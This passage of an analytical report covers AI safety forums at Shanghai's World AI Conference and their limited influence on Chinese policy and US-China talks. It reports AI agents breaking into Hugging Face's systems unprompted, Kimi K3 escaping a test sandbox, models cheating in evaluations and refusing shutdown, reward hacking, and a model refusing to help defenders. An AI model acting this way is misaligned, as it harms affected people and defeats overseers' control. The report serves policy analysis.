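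Xue presented a draft index of 92 countries' AI capacity. His team scored countries on both using AI and governing it, to find out whether governance keeps up with development, and concluded that in many countries it does not. This comparison has the same problem as the 45-degree law, because the size of any gap depends on how the team chose to score each side.

The forum's main contribution to safety was a framework for governing AI agents, which Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua launched. *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, describes it as a way to assess what an agent can do, classify the threats it poses and choose a policy response. The forum also launched a scheme to test and rate AI in cars. Alexander De Croo, who heads the UN Development Programme, spoke mainly about health care, education and farming in poorer countries.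 The institute's account of the day doesn't mention anyone raising loss of control or CBRN misuse.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who also wrote for DigiChina, heard a similar mix at the smaller forums. Speakers asked whether an agent should have legal status and liability, whether humanoid robots should carry lifelong identity numbers, and how agents from different countries could work together. These questions matter to businesses, and people can care about them without fearing an AI takeover. Some also bear on control, since investigators can't trace an agent's actions without knowing whose agent it is.

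### The closed-door workshop on evaluation

Later on 18 July, CnAISDA ran an evening workshop with three Tsinghua bodies and a state research academy. Its subjects were closer to the concerns of Bengio and Hinton. In his opening remarks, Andrew Yao named three kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion. The last probably refers to people losing the ability to think for themselves as they rely more on AI. He argued that countries build trust through open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat.

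Three speakers described ways of measuring AI. Xue discussed national capability, Xu Wei of Tsinghua discussed safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model. Maturity models, which software engineers have used for decades, grade how well an organisation carries out a process, from improvised to systematic. Unlike safety benchmarks, they don't test the AI itself, so a company's grade may not reflect how safe its AI is.

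More than 70 people took part, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. They included members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. The institute doesn't name the delegates or say which of them worked for governments. Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India have AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and the participants discussed what such institutions should do. That made the workshop a natural place for CnAISDA to meet its counterparts, but the Tsinghua institute reports no agreement between them.

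### Proposals for cooperation without trust

Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, heard what he considered the strongest case for cooperation at a session on artificial general intelligence. The speakers drew on private international law, the rules courts use to decide which country's law applies to a cross-border dispute. Those rules let countries keep their own laws and still deal with each other's. By analogy, China and the United States could regulate AI differently but agree on what counts as an incident, how to report one and which incidents are urgent. They could also recognise each other's test results.

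The speakers cited as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and manoeuvring rules to avoid collisions. Neither side had to trust the other's intentions. But a warship's crew can see when another ship ignores a signal, whereas an AI incident can happen entirely inside one company's computers, and a foreign government may learn of it only if someone reports it. Shared definitions would make honest reports easier to understand, but they would not make anyone more likely to report honestly.

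Several Chinese contacts also told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. IDAIS scientists had asked for something close to this in Shanghai in 2025, when they called for global verification, but left it out of their London statement. Graylin doesn't name the contacts, and it is easier to support inspections in conversation than to consent to an actual visit.

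On a panel about international cooperation, Triolo suggested a less ambitious starting point. He described a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory organisation in the United States that other countries might eventually join. He also argued for independent evaluators. Triolo is enthusiastic about the progress of China's safety institutions, but he is partly a participant, since he advises companies on Chinese technology policy and spoke at the Tsinghua forum. He still acknowledged that the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models, may evaluate its competitors' models, and has no evident legal power to demand access to them before release.

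### Who came and who did not

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most senior Chinese speaker | Premier Li Qiang | President Xi Jinping |
| Countries represented | Guests from more than 30 countries and regions | Official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations |
| Invited guests | Over 1,500 | 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers |
| Western researchers taking part, among others | Hinton, Bengio and Russell | Bengio (remotely), Nelson, Sutton and Brassard |

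The 2025 totals come from the Belt and Road Portal (2025), a Chinese government website, and the 2026 totals from the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The two sites counted different things, but the growth in 2026 was evidently in diplomatic delegations rather than experts. The foreign leaders were the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, along with Guterres. The Shanghai government also reported 11 winners of the Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal, though it is unclear whether that includes people who spoke by video.

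The leading American AI labs seem to have had no speakers at the conference. Graylin, Triolo and Sacks were all in Shanghai and wrote about the panels in some detail, but they mention no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and no serving American official. They also don't mention Hinton, Russell or Schmidt, who all spoke the year before. Three visitors couldn't cover all 432 foreign speakers, so an omission from their accounts is only moderate evidence that someone was absent.

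According to Brookings, the G7 governments brought the executives of frontier AI companies to the leaders' table at their summit in Évian, France, a few weeks earlier. Much of the practical discussion about American models therefore took place among people who weren't in Shanghai.

Relations between the American and Chinese governments were poor that week, although they had launched an official dialogue on AI in May. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Donald Trump attacked Beijing in a prime-time television broadcast moments before Xi spoke. Graylin's contacts complained most about American export controls and blacklists.

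### Kimi K3 and the Hugging Face attack

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model as the conference began and claimed that it was the world's largest open model. Sacks found that Moonshot's exhibition stand was plain and offered visitors free use of its models if they followed the company on social media. A staff member told her that this was "the next DeepSeek moment", a reference to the Chinese model that had alarmed American investors in early 2025.

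The release gave Xi's support for open source an immediate example. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank whose Duncan Cass-Beggs had spoken at the 2024 forum, treats the release as evidence that Chinese companies choose openness for business reasons as well as political ones. Officials in Washington reportedly considered ways to keep Chinese open models out of the United States, including blacklisting companies and an executive order. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) discusses why none of these tools fits the problem. A ban can stop American companies from buying a service but can't remove files that people have already downloaded.

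Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. When Graylin asked the heads of Chinese laboratories, they said the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. He thought they might not have been told yet, officials might disagree among themselves, or the planned restrictions might be narrower than reported.

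In the month's other major event, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day WAICO's founders signed their agreement. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, the last day of WAIC, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). People discussing agents in Shanghai that week could have known about the attack, but they probably didn't know until the closing day, if then, that AI agents had carried it out on their own.

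Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself after an American company's model refused to help. Loke cites this as evidence that the two countries' interests in AI are not simply opposed. The case also shows a problem with the safety scores in Concordia AI's monitor, which rise when a model refuses harmful requests. A model that can't tell attackers from defenders may score well but leave defenders without help. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission because the model is open, but an attacker could have done the same.

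Speakers at the session on artificial general intelligence had proposed an incident-reporting scheme with a common form and an agreed telephone number. The scheme would have been of little use between 13 and 20 July, because the company responsible for the attack did not yet know it was responsible.

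## Have the meetings changed policy or company practice in China?

Chinese policy on severe AI risk has changed considerably since July 2024, when Concordia AI hosted its safety forum at WAIC. By September 2026 a national standards committee had warned about AI that improves itself, Xi Jinping had spoken publicly about loss of control, and a leading developer had delayed releasing a model because it was so good at hacking. Speakers at the forums had raised self-improvement, loss of control and misuse earlier, so the forums may have contributed to these changes. But over the same period Chinese models became much stronger, AI agents broke into a real company, and foreign researchers published a large literature available in Beijing, all of which may also have contributed.

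### What would count as influence

A forum influences policy when an idea raised there shapes a later rule, standard or company practice. A citation is the best evidence of this. A speaker who later helped to write the rule would also be good evidence, as would an unusual phrase that appears both at the forum and in the rule. Timing alone proves little, because official texts take months to draft and one published a few weeks after a forum was probably almost finished when the forum met.

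In one case, the Shanghai AI Laboratory took the red lines in its 2024 paper on the 45-degree law from the statement that IDAIS scientists had signed in Beijing. But their meeting was not part of WAIC, and the paper is not binding.

Chinese officials rarely reveal who advised them or which advice they rejected, so a forum could influence policy without leaving any trace. The lack of a documented link between a forum and a policy is therefore only weak evidence that the forum had no effect, though it is no reason to assume that it had one.

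### TC260's safety framework

TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework (a different document from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Framework) every September since 2024. The framework isn't binding, but the Carnegie Endowment suggested in October 2025 that it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. An idea from WAIC might well appear there before it became a rule.

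| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Loss of control | An extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control | A new principle on preventing loss of control, and an annex on ultimate human control | A warning about self-improving AI, and an appendix on managing agents |
| Form | General principles and countermeasures | More than 30 measures covering research, deployment, operation and use | Five grades of risk, and rules for supervised trials |

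Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework already covered frontier risks, including self-aware AI and the use of AI by malicious people to learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #17*, judged the framework's treatment of frontier risks "substantial". TC260 released version 1.0 only two months after the 2024 forum, which is too soon for the forum to explain much of its content.

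TC260 wrote the framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had announced in October 2023, according to the introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), in a copy circulated by SESEC, a European standards project. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, traces Chinese signals on AI governance back to 2017, a year before the first WAIC. The Communist Party called for an "AI safety supervision system" in July 2024, the same month as the forum, but it must have drafted most of that text earlier.

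Version 2.0 of the framework came out seven weeks after the 2025 safety plenary and gave loss of control more prominence. The drafters attributed the update to technical breakthroughs "beyond expectation", according to People's Daily's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, meaning reasoning models and small open models that are cheap to run. They also explained that models might reveal weapons knowledge because developers train them on very broad data and some systems can look up further documents while they run.

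The People's Daily article also points to a possible route for the forums' influence. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who had presented the 45-degree law at Concordia AI's 2024 forum, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 for the regulator's website. He said its aim had moved from only preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that it protected the long-term survival of humanity as well as national security and social stability. So the regulator was willing to have a speaker from the safety forums explain its policy to the public. That doesn't show that he wrote any of the policy, and a researcher at a state-backed laboratory probably doesn't need a conference to reach a regulator.

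TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the closest match between an official text and a WAIC talk. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether its development could go beyond human prediction and control. Fourteen months earlier, Zheng Nanning told the Main Forum that self-improving AI could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

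The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the wording is fairly ordinary. Even if it isn't, WAIC is only one of the ways the idea could have reached the drafters. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI three months before his talk, and the IDAIS scientists had proposed a red line on self-improvement in 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names only two of the institutes and companies that drafted the framework, a research academy for cyberspace and the regulator's data and technology centre.

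Version 3.0 also has an appendix on agents. OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site, compares the appendix's requirements to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and its operator cancels its credentials when it is taken out of service. The site reports that the drafters discuss real cases of models that cheated in evaluations and refused to shut down. The Shanghai Consensus made a similar claim about current systems in 2025, but the drafters could have read the experiments directly.

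Chinese policy writers read Western safety research. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, looked at a 2025 AI safety report whose four authors had ties to CAICT, its industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The report cited a working paper on jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety training) by researchers at a German institute. The newsletter's editor concluded that Chinese scholars and policymakers are "very plugged into" foreign developments. People that well informed would not need to meet Yoshua Bengio at WAIC to learn his views.

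### Where Xi's words came from

Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks at WAIC 2026 probably came from TC260's framework, which sorts AI risks into inherent (内生), application and derivative (衍生) risks. Xi used the first and third terms. The English text of version 3.0 translates 衍生 as both "secondary" and "derivative". Accounts differ on whether the derivative category dates from 2024 or 2025, but both years are well before Xi's speech.

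This origin makes the phrase's meaning less clear. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina, thought it might be a cue that Xi worries about safety flaws in the design of models. But the inherent category in TC260's scheme has always been much wider. It includes decisions that nobody can explain, biased training data, leaks of personal information and, according to OhmyNews, in version 3.0 even the loss of supplies through foreign export controls. An official who asks for action on inherent risks might therefore be thinking about chip supplies.

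Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about alignment in the sense that foreign safety researchers use the word. She pointed to an essay that the Party's main theoretical journal published the day before the speech. It suggested a wider idea of human control, including preserving people's judgement and power as they come to rely on AI. Andrew Yao raised a similar concern at the closed-door workshop that week when he warned of "cognitive erosion".

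Xiaomeng Lu attributed the change of tone to the progress of Chinese models. She argued that while they lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she said, Beijing needs to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns if it wants to lead. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

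The dates fit Lu's explanation better than one that credits the forums. Scientists had been giving much the same warnings in Shanghai since 2024, but the leaders' language changed most in 2026, and it changed before that year's conference. Xi had warned about loss of control over future technologies in January, and Premier Li Qiang told the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian in June that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Lu noticed that Xi had also given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before WAIC.

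WAIC shaped policy language in one respect. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) opens with four questions, the first being how people should coexist with thinking machines, and links them to Xi's address at the conference. Two months after the speech, the preface to version 3.0 described the document as seeking answers to the four "questions of the times" about AI. The day after the release of version 3.0, a Foreign Ministry spokesman told reporters that China takes "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

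So the president seems to have picked up the committee's vocabulary, and his questions then went back to the committee and on to the diplomats. This route is much better documented than any that starts at a side forum, and it runs entirely inside the Chinese state, which used the conference as a public platform.

### The regulator's warnings in 2026

On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass their sandboxes (the sealed environments where developers test them), get round safety limits and attack real systems outside. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard, includes the remark. Chinese regulators rarely describe loss of control so concretely.

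It also closely describes what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. Dawn Song and others had discussed agents with dangerous subgoals at the 2024 forum, but the July incident is the likelier cause, because a regulator who had just seen it happen would not have needed the forum to point out the risk.

Concordia AI reported that the regulator had also flagged risks from combining AI with biology. No comparable incident explains this warning. The forums and the people around them had paid considerable attention to biology. Yu Xiaohui spoke about CBRN misuse at the 2025 plenary, and the London statement in April 2026 dealt with biological attacks. But TC260 had described in version 2.0 how terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, so the regulator could have taken the subject from its own standards committee.

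Other parts of the government were slower. The arms control white paper published in late 2025 mentioned AI and dual-use chemicals but no other CBRN or cyber risk from AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Arms control officials ought to have been among the first to respond if the forums had influenced the government as a whole.

The most practical measures concern AI agents. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first to regulate agents as a separate subject rather than as another use of language models. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers have to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, and users must keep the final say over decisions.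 China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the world's first.

"Operational loss of control" can mean something much less drastic than Hinton's tiger analogy. An agent that deleted the wrong customer records would count, even if it did nothing to preserve itself. Researchers at WAIC had brought up the subject of agents in 2024, and the first version of the company commitments mentioned them that December, so the forums took up the subject before the regulator did. But by 2026 companies were selling agents as office assistants and building them into phones, and the regulator would have had to write rules for so many new products even without the forums.

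Some of the official alarm comes from rivalry with the United States. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security nationwide. His fear of another country's AI is nearly the opposite of the shared interest in preventing an AI takeover that Hinton had hoped would bring governments together.

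### What regulators and laboratories mean by safety

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended WAIC 2026, gives a discouraging account of it in the collection by Graylin and colleagues. He reports that contacts close to the regulators defined safety in practice as security and control of information, meaning that a model's output must comply with the state's content rules and avoid politically sensitive topics. They paid comparatively little attention to CBRN misuse. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were starting to take it up.

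Graylin found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, which they already find burdensome, rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. Several argued that American limits on chips make AI less safe because a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners on testing. That may be true, but the argument also suits companies that want the chips. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain much support in Beijing and that joint work against criminals and terrorists had better prospects.

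His contacts are anonymous, and he spoke to them before the regulator's September warning. But documents from forum participants support him. Some months after two of its staff signed the Shanghai Consensus, CAICT published a long report on AI safety. The report accepted that losing control of AGI was possible but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

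CAICT did act on misuse. At about the same time, it tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Companies and police already face hacking, so the tests may show only that the institute prefers risks it can measure now.

China's binding rules deal with other subjects, such as AI companions. In April 2026 the regulator and four other agencies completed a regulation on these services. They narrowed its scope to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and softened several duties for companies, but strengthened protections for children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). TC260 released guidelines on responding to AI emergencies two months after the 2025 workshop on AI crises, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they do not explicitly address frontier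 risks.

China also still lacks the general AI law that Zhang Linghan wanted as a "calling card" in 2024. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Scholars have written their own drafts, one of which proposes licences for high-risk AI work. None of these has become law so far, which supports Geopolitechs' 2025 view that academic debates about AI governance had only limited influence on policymaking.

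Paul Triolo, in the same collection as Graylin, is much more positive. He argues that foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's AI safety institute was, because Beijing was building a network instead. The Shanghai AI Laboratory supplies the engineering, including OpenCompass, a platform that runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models. Tsinghua works on international evaluation standards. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing studies catastrophic and existential risks and built the ForesightSafety Bench tests. CAICT and TC260 write standards. Triolo sees the same division of work among overlapping institutions in China's semiconductor and biotechnology policies.

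The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile because they describe different groups. Triolo describes the evaluators, who organise the safety sessions and speak at them, while Graylin describes the regulators and developers the evaluators would have to persuade. Triolo concedes that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory's findings influence regulatory approval. The forums may well have helped the evaluators meet their foreign counterparts and see themselves as part of one field. Whether that affects policy depends on whether regulators or developers have to consider the evaluators' findings.

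Even for the evaluators, there is clearer evidence of influence from foreign work than from the meetings. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its 2025 tests with Inspect, software that Britain's AI Security Institute had published for anyone to download and use, as AI Frontiers pointed out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the laboratory's work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in the risks it studied and the methods it used.

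### What companies did

The commitments that Chinese companies renewed at the 2025 plenary are the most direct product of any WAIC safety session, but it is doubtful that they changed the companies' behaviour. AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory of the earlier Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere also complied unevenly, so the problem is partly a weakness of voluntary promises in general.

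The reason for DeepSeek's absence from the 2025 round isn't public. The company had become internationally famous since signing the original text, and it may have wanted less exposure or just skipped the event. Its absence weakens the claim that the forums represent Chinese developers, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek neglects safety. In October 2026 Concordia AI wrote about how the company deals with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its developers measure success. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to work on this, since an agent that cheats on its tasks is less useful to customers.

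The best case that the meetings influenced a company is Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. This closely resembles the staged release that the companion framework for open-weight models recommends in the yellow zone.

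Three employees of Z.ai, the company that acted on the idea, co-wrote the companion paper. Z.ai's chief executive had signed the IDAIS red lines in 2024, when the company was still known abroad as Zhipu AI.

It is less certain which came first. The companion came out some time after July, and Z.ai's staff may have been writing down what their company already intended to do. The company had other reasons to be careful. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already restricted their most capable hacking models to registered organisations, a more permanent measure than a delay. US officials were considering ways to keep Chinese open models out of the country, and the Hugging Face attack had happened a month earlier. Any of these could have led to a two-week delay, but the companion better explains why the delay took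 this form.

The delay gave security companies two weeks to find and fix some of the weaknesses GLM-5.3 could detect before attackers had the weights too.

Two other changes are harder to connect to WAIC. ByteDance set up a new safety department, which Concordia AI covered in October 2026. ByteDance's head of research had signed the IDAIS red lines, but two and a half years earlier. Moonshot limited the use of Kimi for cyber offence, according to a Concordia AI headline later that month. Researchers had reported that Kimi K3 broke out of a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. That embarrassing result seems a more likely motive for Moonshot than discussions at WAIC.

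China also introduced new export controls on AI that month. Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open models. While such controls were still a rumour, Arcesati warned that they might reflect fear of losing technology to foreigners rather than concern about unsafe models. They too are therefore poor evidence of the forums' influence.

### The official dialogue between the United States and China

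The US and Chinese governments agreed to resume official talks on AI when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The only earlier round, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, said Beijing had used the meetings under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge.

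Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the two sides also had different aims for the earlier talks. China treated them as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much as it had treated climate talks, while the White House's National Security Council and the State Department, which led for the American side, saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

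Anthropic's Mythos model, which is skilled at hacking, did more than any conference to restart US-China talks on AI safety. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast with Matt Sheehan and the former White House China director Julian Gewirtz, introduces AI safety as suddenly back on the agenda because of Mythos. The American National Security Agency was already testing the model, which must have made officials in Beijing pay closer attention.

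The expert channels supplied some of the arguments. Concordia AI summarised an article by Chinese experts, written around the time of the summit, that cited both Mythos and the International AI Safety Report, whose interim version Bengio had presented at the 2024 forum. The experts warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a solution. The report was public and many governments had contributed to it, so the experts could have found it without the Shanghai forum.

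The IDAIS scientists signed their London statement less than a month before the summit. It dealt with cyberattacks by groups with few resources, a subject both governments could discuss without accusing each other. Nobody has documented that the statement influenced the talks. Tsinghua AIR posted the Chinese text on 27 May, after the leaders had met.

The talks produced a first concrete result in September. After Xi met Trump in the United States, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The incident channel is the item in the official record that most resembles what experts had been discussing in Shanghai, at the 2025 workshop on AI crises and in the 2026 proposals for reporting incidents.

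The hotline does resemble the workshop's ideas, but the hosts never published the workshop's proposals, and governments have set up hotlines for other dangers since the Cold War. After July 2026, any official could see why a hotline was needed. The record shows at most that the workshop had prepared some of the people who were later asked for advice.

Outside experts mostly wanted the talks to stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended exchanging technical best practice on cyber threats, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, while leaving out export controls and open-source policy. It also recommended delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, which would give researchers from the safety forums a formal role. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without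 agencies able to test models, set thresholds and authorise further action, a leaders' agreement yields "a channel rather than a process".

### Safety in parallel or safety by agreement

At Concordia AI's 2024 forum, Sheehan described two ways countries could work on AI safety. Under safety by agreement, governments negotiate common limits on AI and find ways to check that everyone keeps them. Under what he called "safety in parallel", each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons, and experts exchange methods so that no country has to discover everything alone. This needs much less trust, because a country that wants to keep its own models from escaping or helping terrorists has no reason to cheat.

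The record up to autumn 2026 fits the view that China and the West are working on AI safety in parallel much better than the view that the meetings have changed Chinese policy or company practice. China has its own framework, its own draft standard for agents and its own evaluators, who use some British software. Z.ai made a release in stages after American companies had restricted theirs. The Chinese and American governments have no common red lines and no inspections, and the incident channel is the nearest they have come to an agreement. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

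But China and the United States sometimes work on different problems. OhmyNews found that version 3.0 of TC260's framework covers the catastrophic risks that American legislators discuss, but also lists threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and foreign export controls. Some of China's safety work therefore goes into controlling speech, and an American official who praised China's progress on safety could be praising that too.

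Acting on safety in parallel also works only while it requires little sacrifice. The steps Chinese companies and regulators have taken so far, including the pledges, the two-week delay and the rules for agents, have required little. But a developer keeping a powerful model off the market for a year would want some assurance that others were waiting too, because a competitor abroad could release one in the meantime. The Shanghai Consensus called for verifiable red lines partly for this reason, and no government has taken up the request.

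## Does Western attendance lend the conference legitimacy?

WAIC's safety sessions seem to have had little influence on Chinese policy, but the people who spoke at them have added to the conference's prestige. A critic could say that Western researchers lend their reputations to a trade fair run by the Chinese state and get very little in return.

### The charge

The closest published version of this criticism comes from Alex Colville, who covered Chinese AI for the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media. In *_China_Chatbot_26*, a newsletter issue on the 2025 conference, he called WAIC "a masterclass in signaling about AI to an international audience". He thought the Chinese government was trying to convince foreign scientists that everyone agrees about AI safety, while playing down disagreements. He was criticizing Beijing, and no named critic seems to have published the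 case against the guests themselves, so the following version is a reconstruction.

WAIC promotes Chinese products and a Chinese-led system of AI governance. Before 2025 it was an almost entirely domestic event, according to AI Frontiers, so it needed foreign participants to justify calling itself a world conference. The 2025 programme included a boxing match between humanoid robots, but a Nobel laureate's keynote made the event look like a serious scientific meeting. His warnings impose no obligations on the hosts, and state newspapers can print only the parts that suit them. Some guests also praise the hosts after returning home.

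The organisers and the press counted the prizewinners who attended. *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (China Daily, 2025) put the number at 12. The city's interest in laureates doesn't seem to depend on what they say. Nearly seven weeks after Hinton's lecture, Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, told a different technology conference in Shanghai that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that people who benefit from the fear stoke it. The city government used the first of these claims as a headline, *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025). Reporting both sides of a real dispute would be fair, but the text of the city's English reports on Hinton's visit doesn't mention the danger he had described.

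Besides crediting Chinese officials with a better grasp of existential risk, Hinton rejected the Western belief that China puts technology before safety, according to Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site that summarised his interview after the trip. The site also reported that several foreign experts said they planned to write reports correcting that belief. Hinton may have viewed China favourably before he arrived, since he recalled relatives who had moved there in the mid-20th century and worked in agriculture.

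### How state media reported the guests

People's Daily's Chinese-language news report on the 2025 conference paraphrases Hinton as saying that a major challenge is to make AI extraordinarily intelligent yet content to assist people. It also includes his proposal that countries share research on keeping AI benign. The report conveys both points accurately but omits his reason for making them, which was that AI might otherwise take over.

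People's Daily did print some warnings, including one from Ngaire Woods, the founding dean of Oxford's school of government. She told the conference that AI agents were turning isolated safety problems into risks for whole systems, and that industry could not handle these risks by regulating itself. She called for more comprehensive and better coordinated governance, which was close to what Beijing was proposing that week. That may have made her easier to quote than Hinton.

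The newspaper report also says guests wanted AI systems to actively learn human preferences rather than merely imitate people. That is Stuart Russell's best-known proposal, but the report doesn't name him or mention his criticism of the AI arms race.

Some of the distortion may be carelessness. According to the same report, Zhou Bowen wanted to replace "creating safe AI" with "making AI safe". But the report's explanation, that developers should build safety in from the start instead of adding it afterwards, only makes sense if the two phrases are swapped.

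A clearer case is the newspaper's column on international affairs, which is published under its own name, He Yin (和音, which Colville translates as "Harmony"). The English version of its column on WAIC, He Yin's *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (2025), never mentions Hinton. It has one sentence on the dangers of AI, saying that AI "entails new and complex risks", followed by a call for broader consensus. It cites Yoshua Bengio for the view that AI products should be global public goods, and concludes that countries should be open and share the technology widely.

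Bengio has made a similar-sounding argument for a different purpose. In a 2025 talk summarised by ITU, he said that countries must manage advanced AI as a global public good, with technical and governance guardrails, and not leave it solely to markets or geopolitical rivalry. In his summary of a later essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), he ties this idea to the catastrophic risks of destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI.

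The column uses "public good" to mean something governments should hand out, whereas Bengio means something they should jointly control because its dangers cross borders. Premier Li Qiang had also called AI an international public good at the conference, meaning mainly that poorer countries should benefit from it. The column therefore attributed Li's idea to Bengio. Bengio's WAIC keynote is poorly documented, and he may have discussed sharing AI products in it, but he is very unlikely to have left out the risks.

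Eric Schmidt got similar treatment. A Global Times (2025) editorial attacked the White House for planning tighter chip export controls and told American politicians to listen to Schmidt, who had said in Shanghai that the two countries should cooperate to keep the world stable. The same sentence cited the view in American media that an emphasis on closed models and "so-called" safety (or security, since *anquan* means both) would make the United States lose its lead. The passage omits the red lines Schmidt had proposed and his warning that users can strip the safeguards from open models.

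When the conference closed, China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reported that experts from China and abroad had "reached a consensus" to coordinate on governance. The scientists who signed the Shanghai Consensus that week did so outside the conference programme and asked for much more than coordination. Other guests, including Russell and Schmidt, had disagreed about whether rivalry in AI is dangerous.

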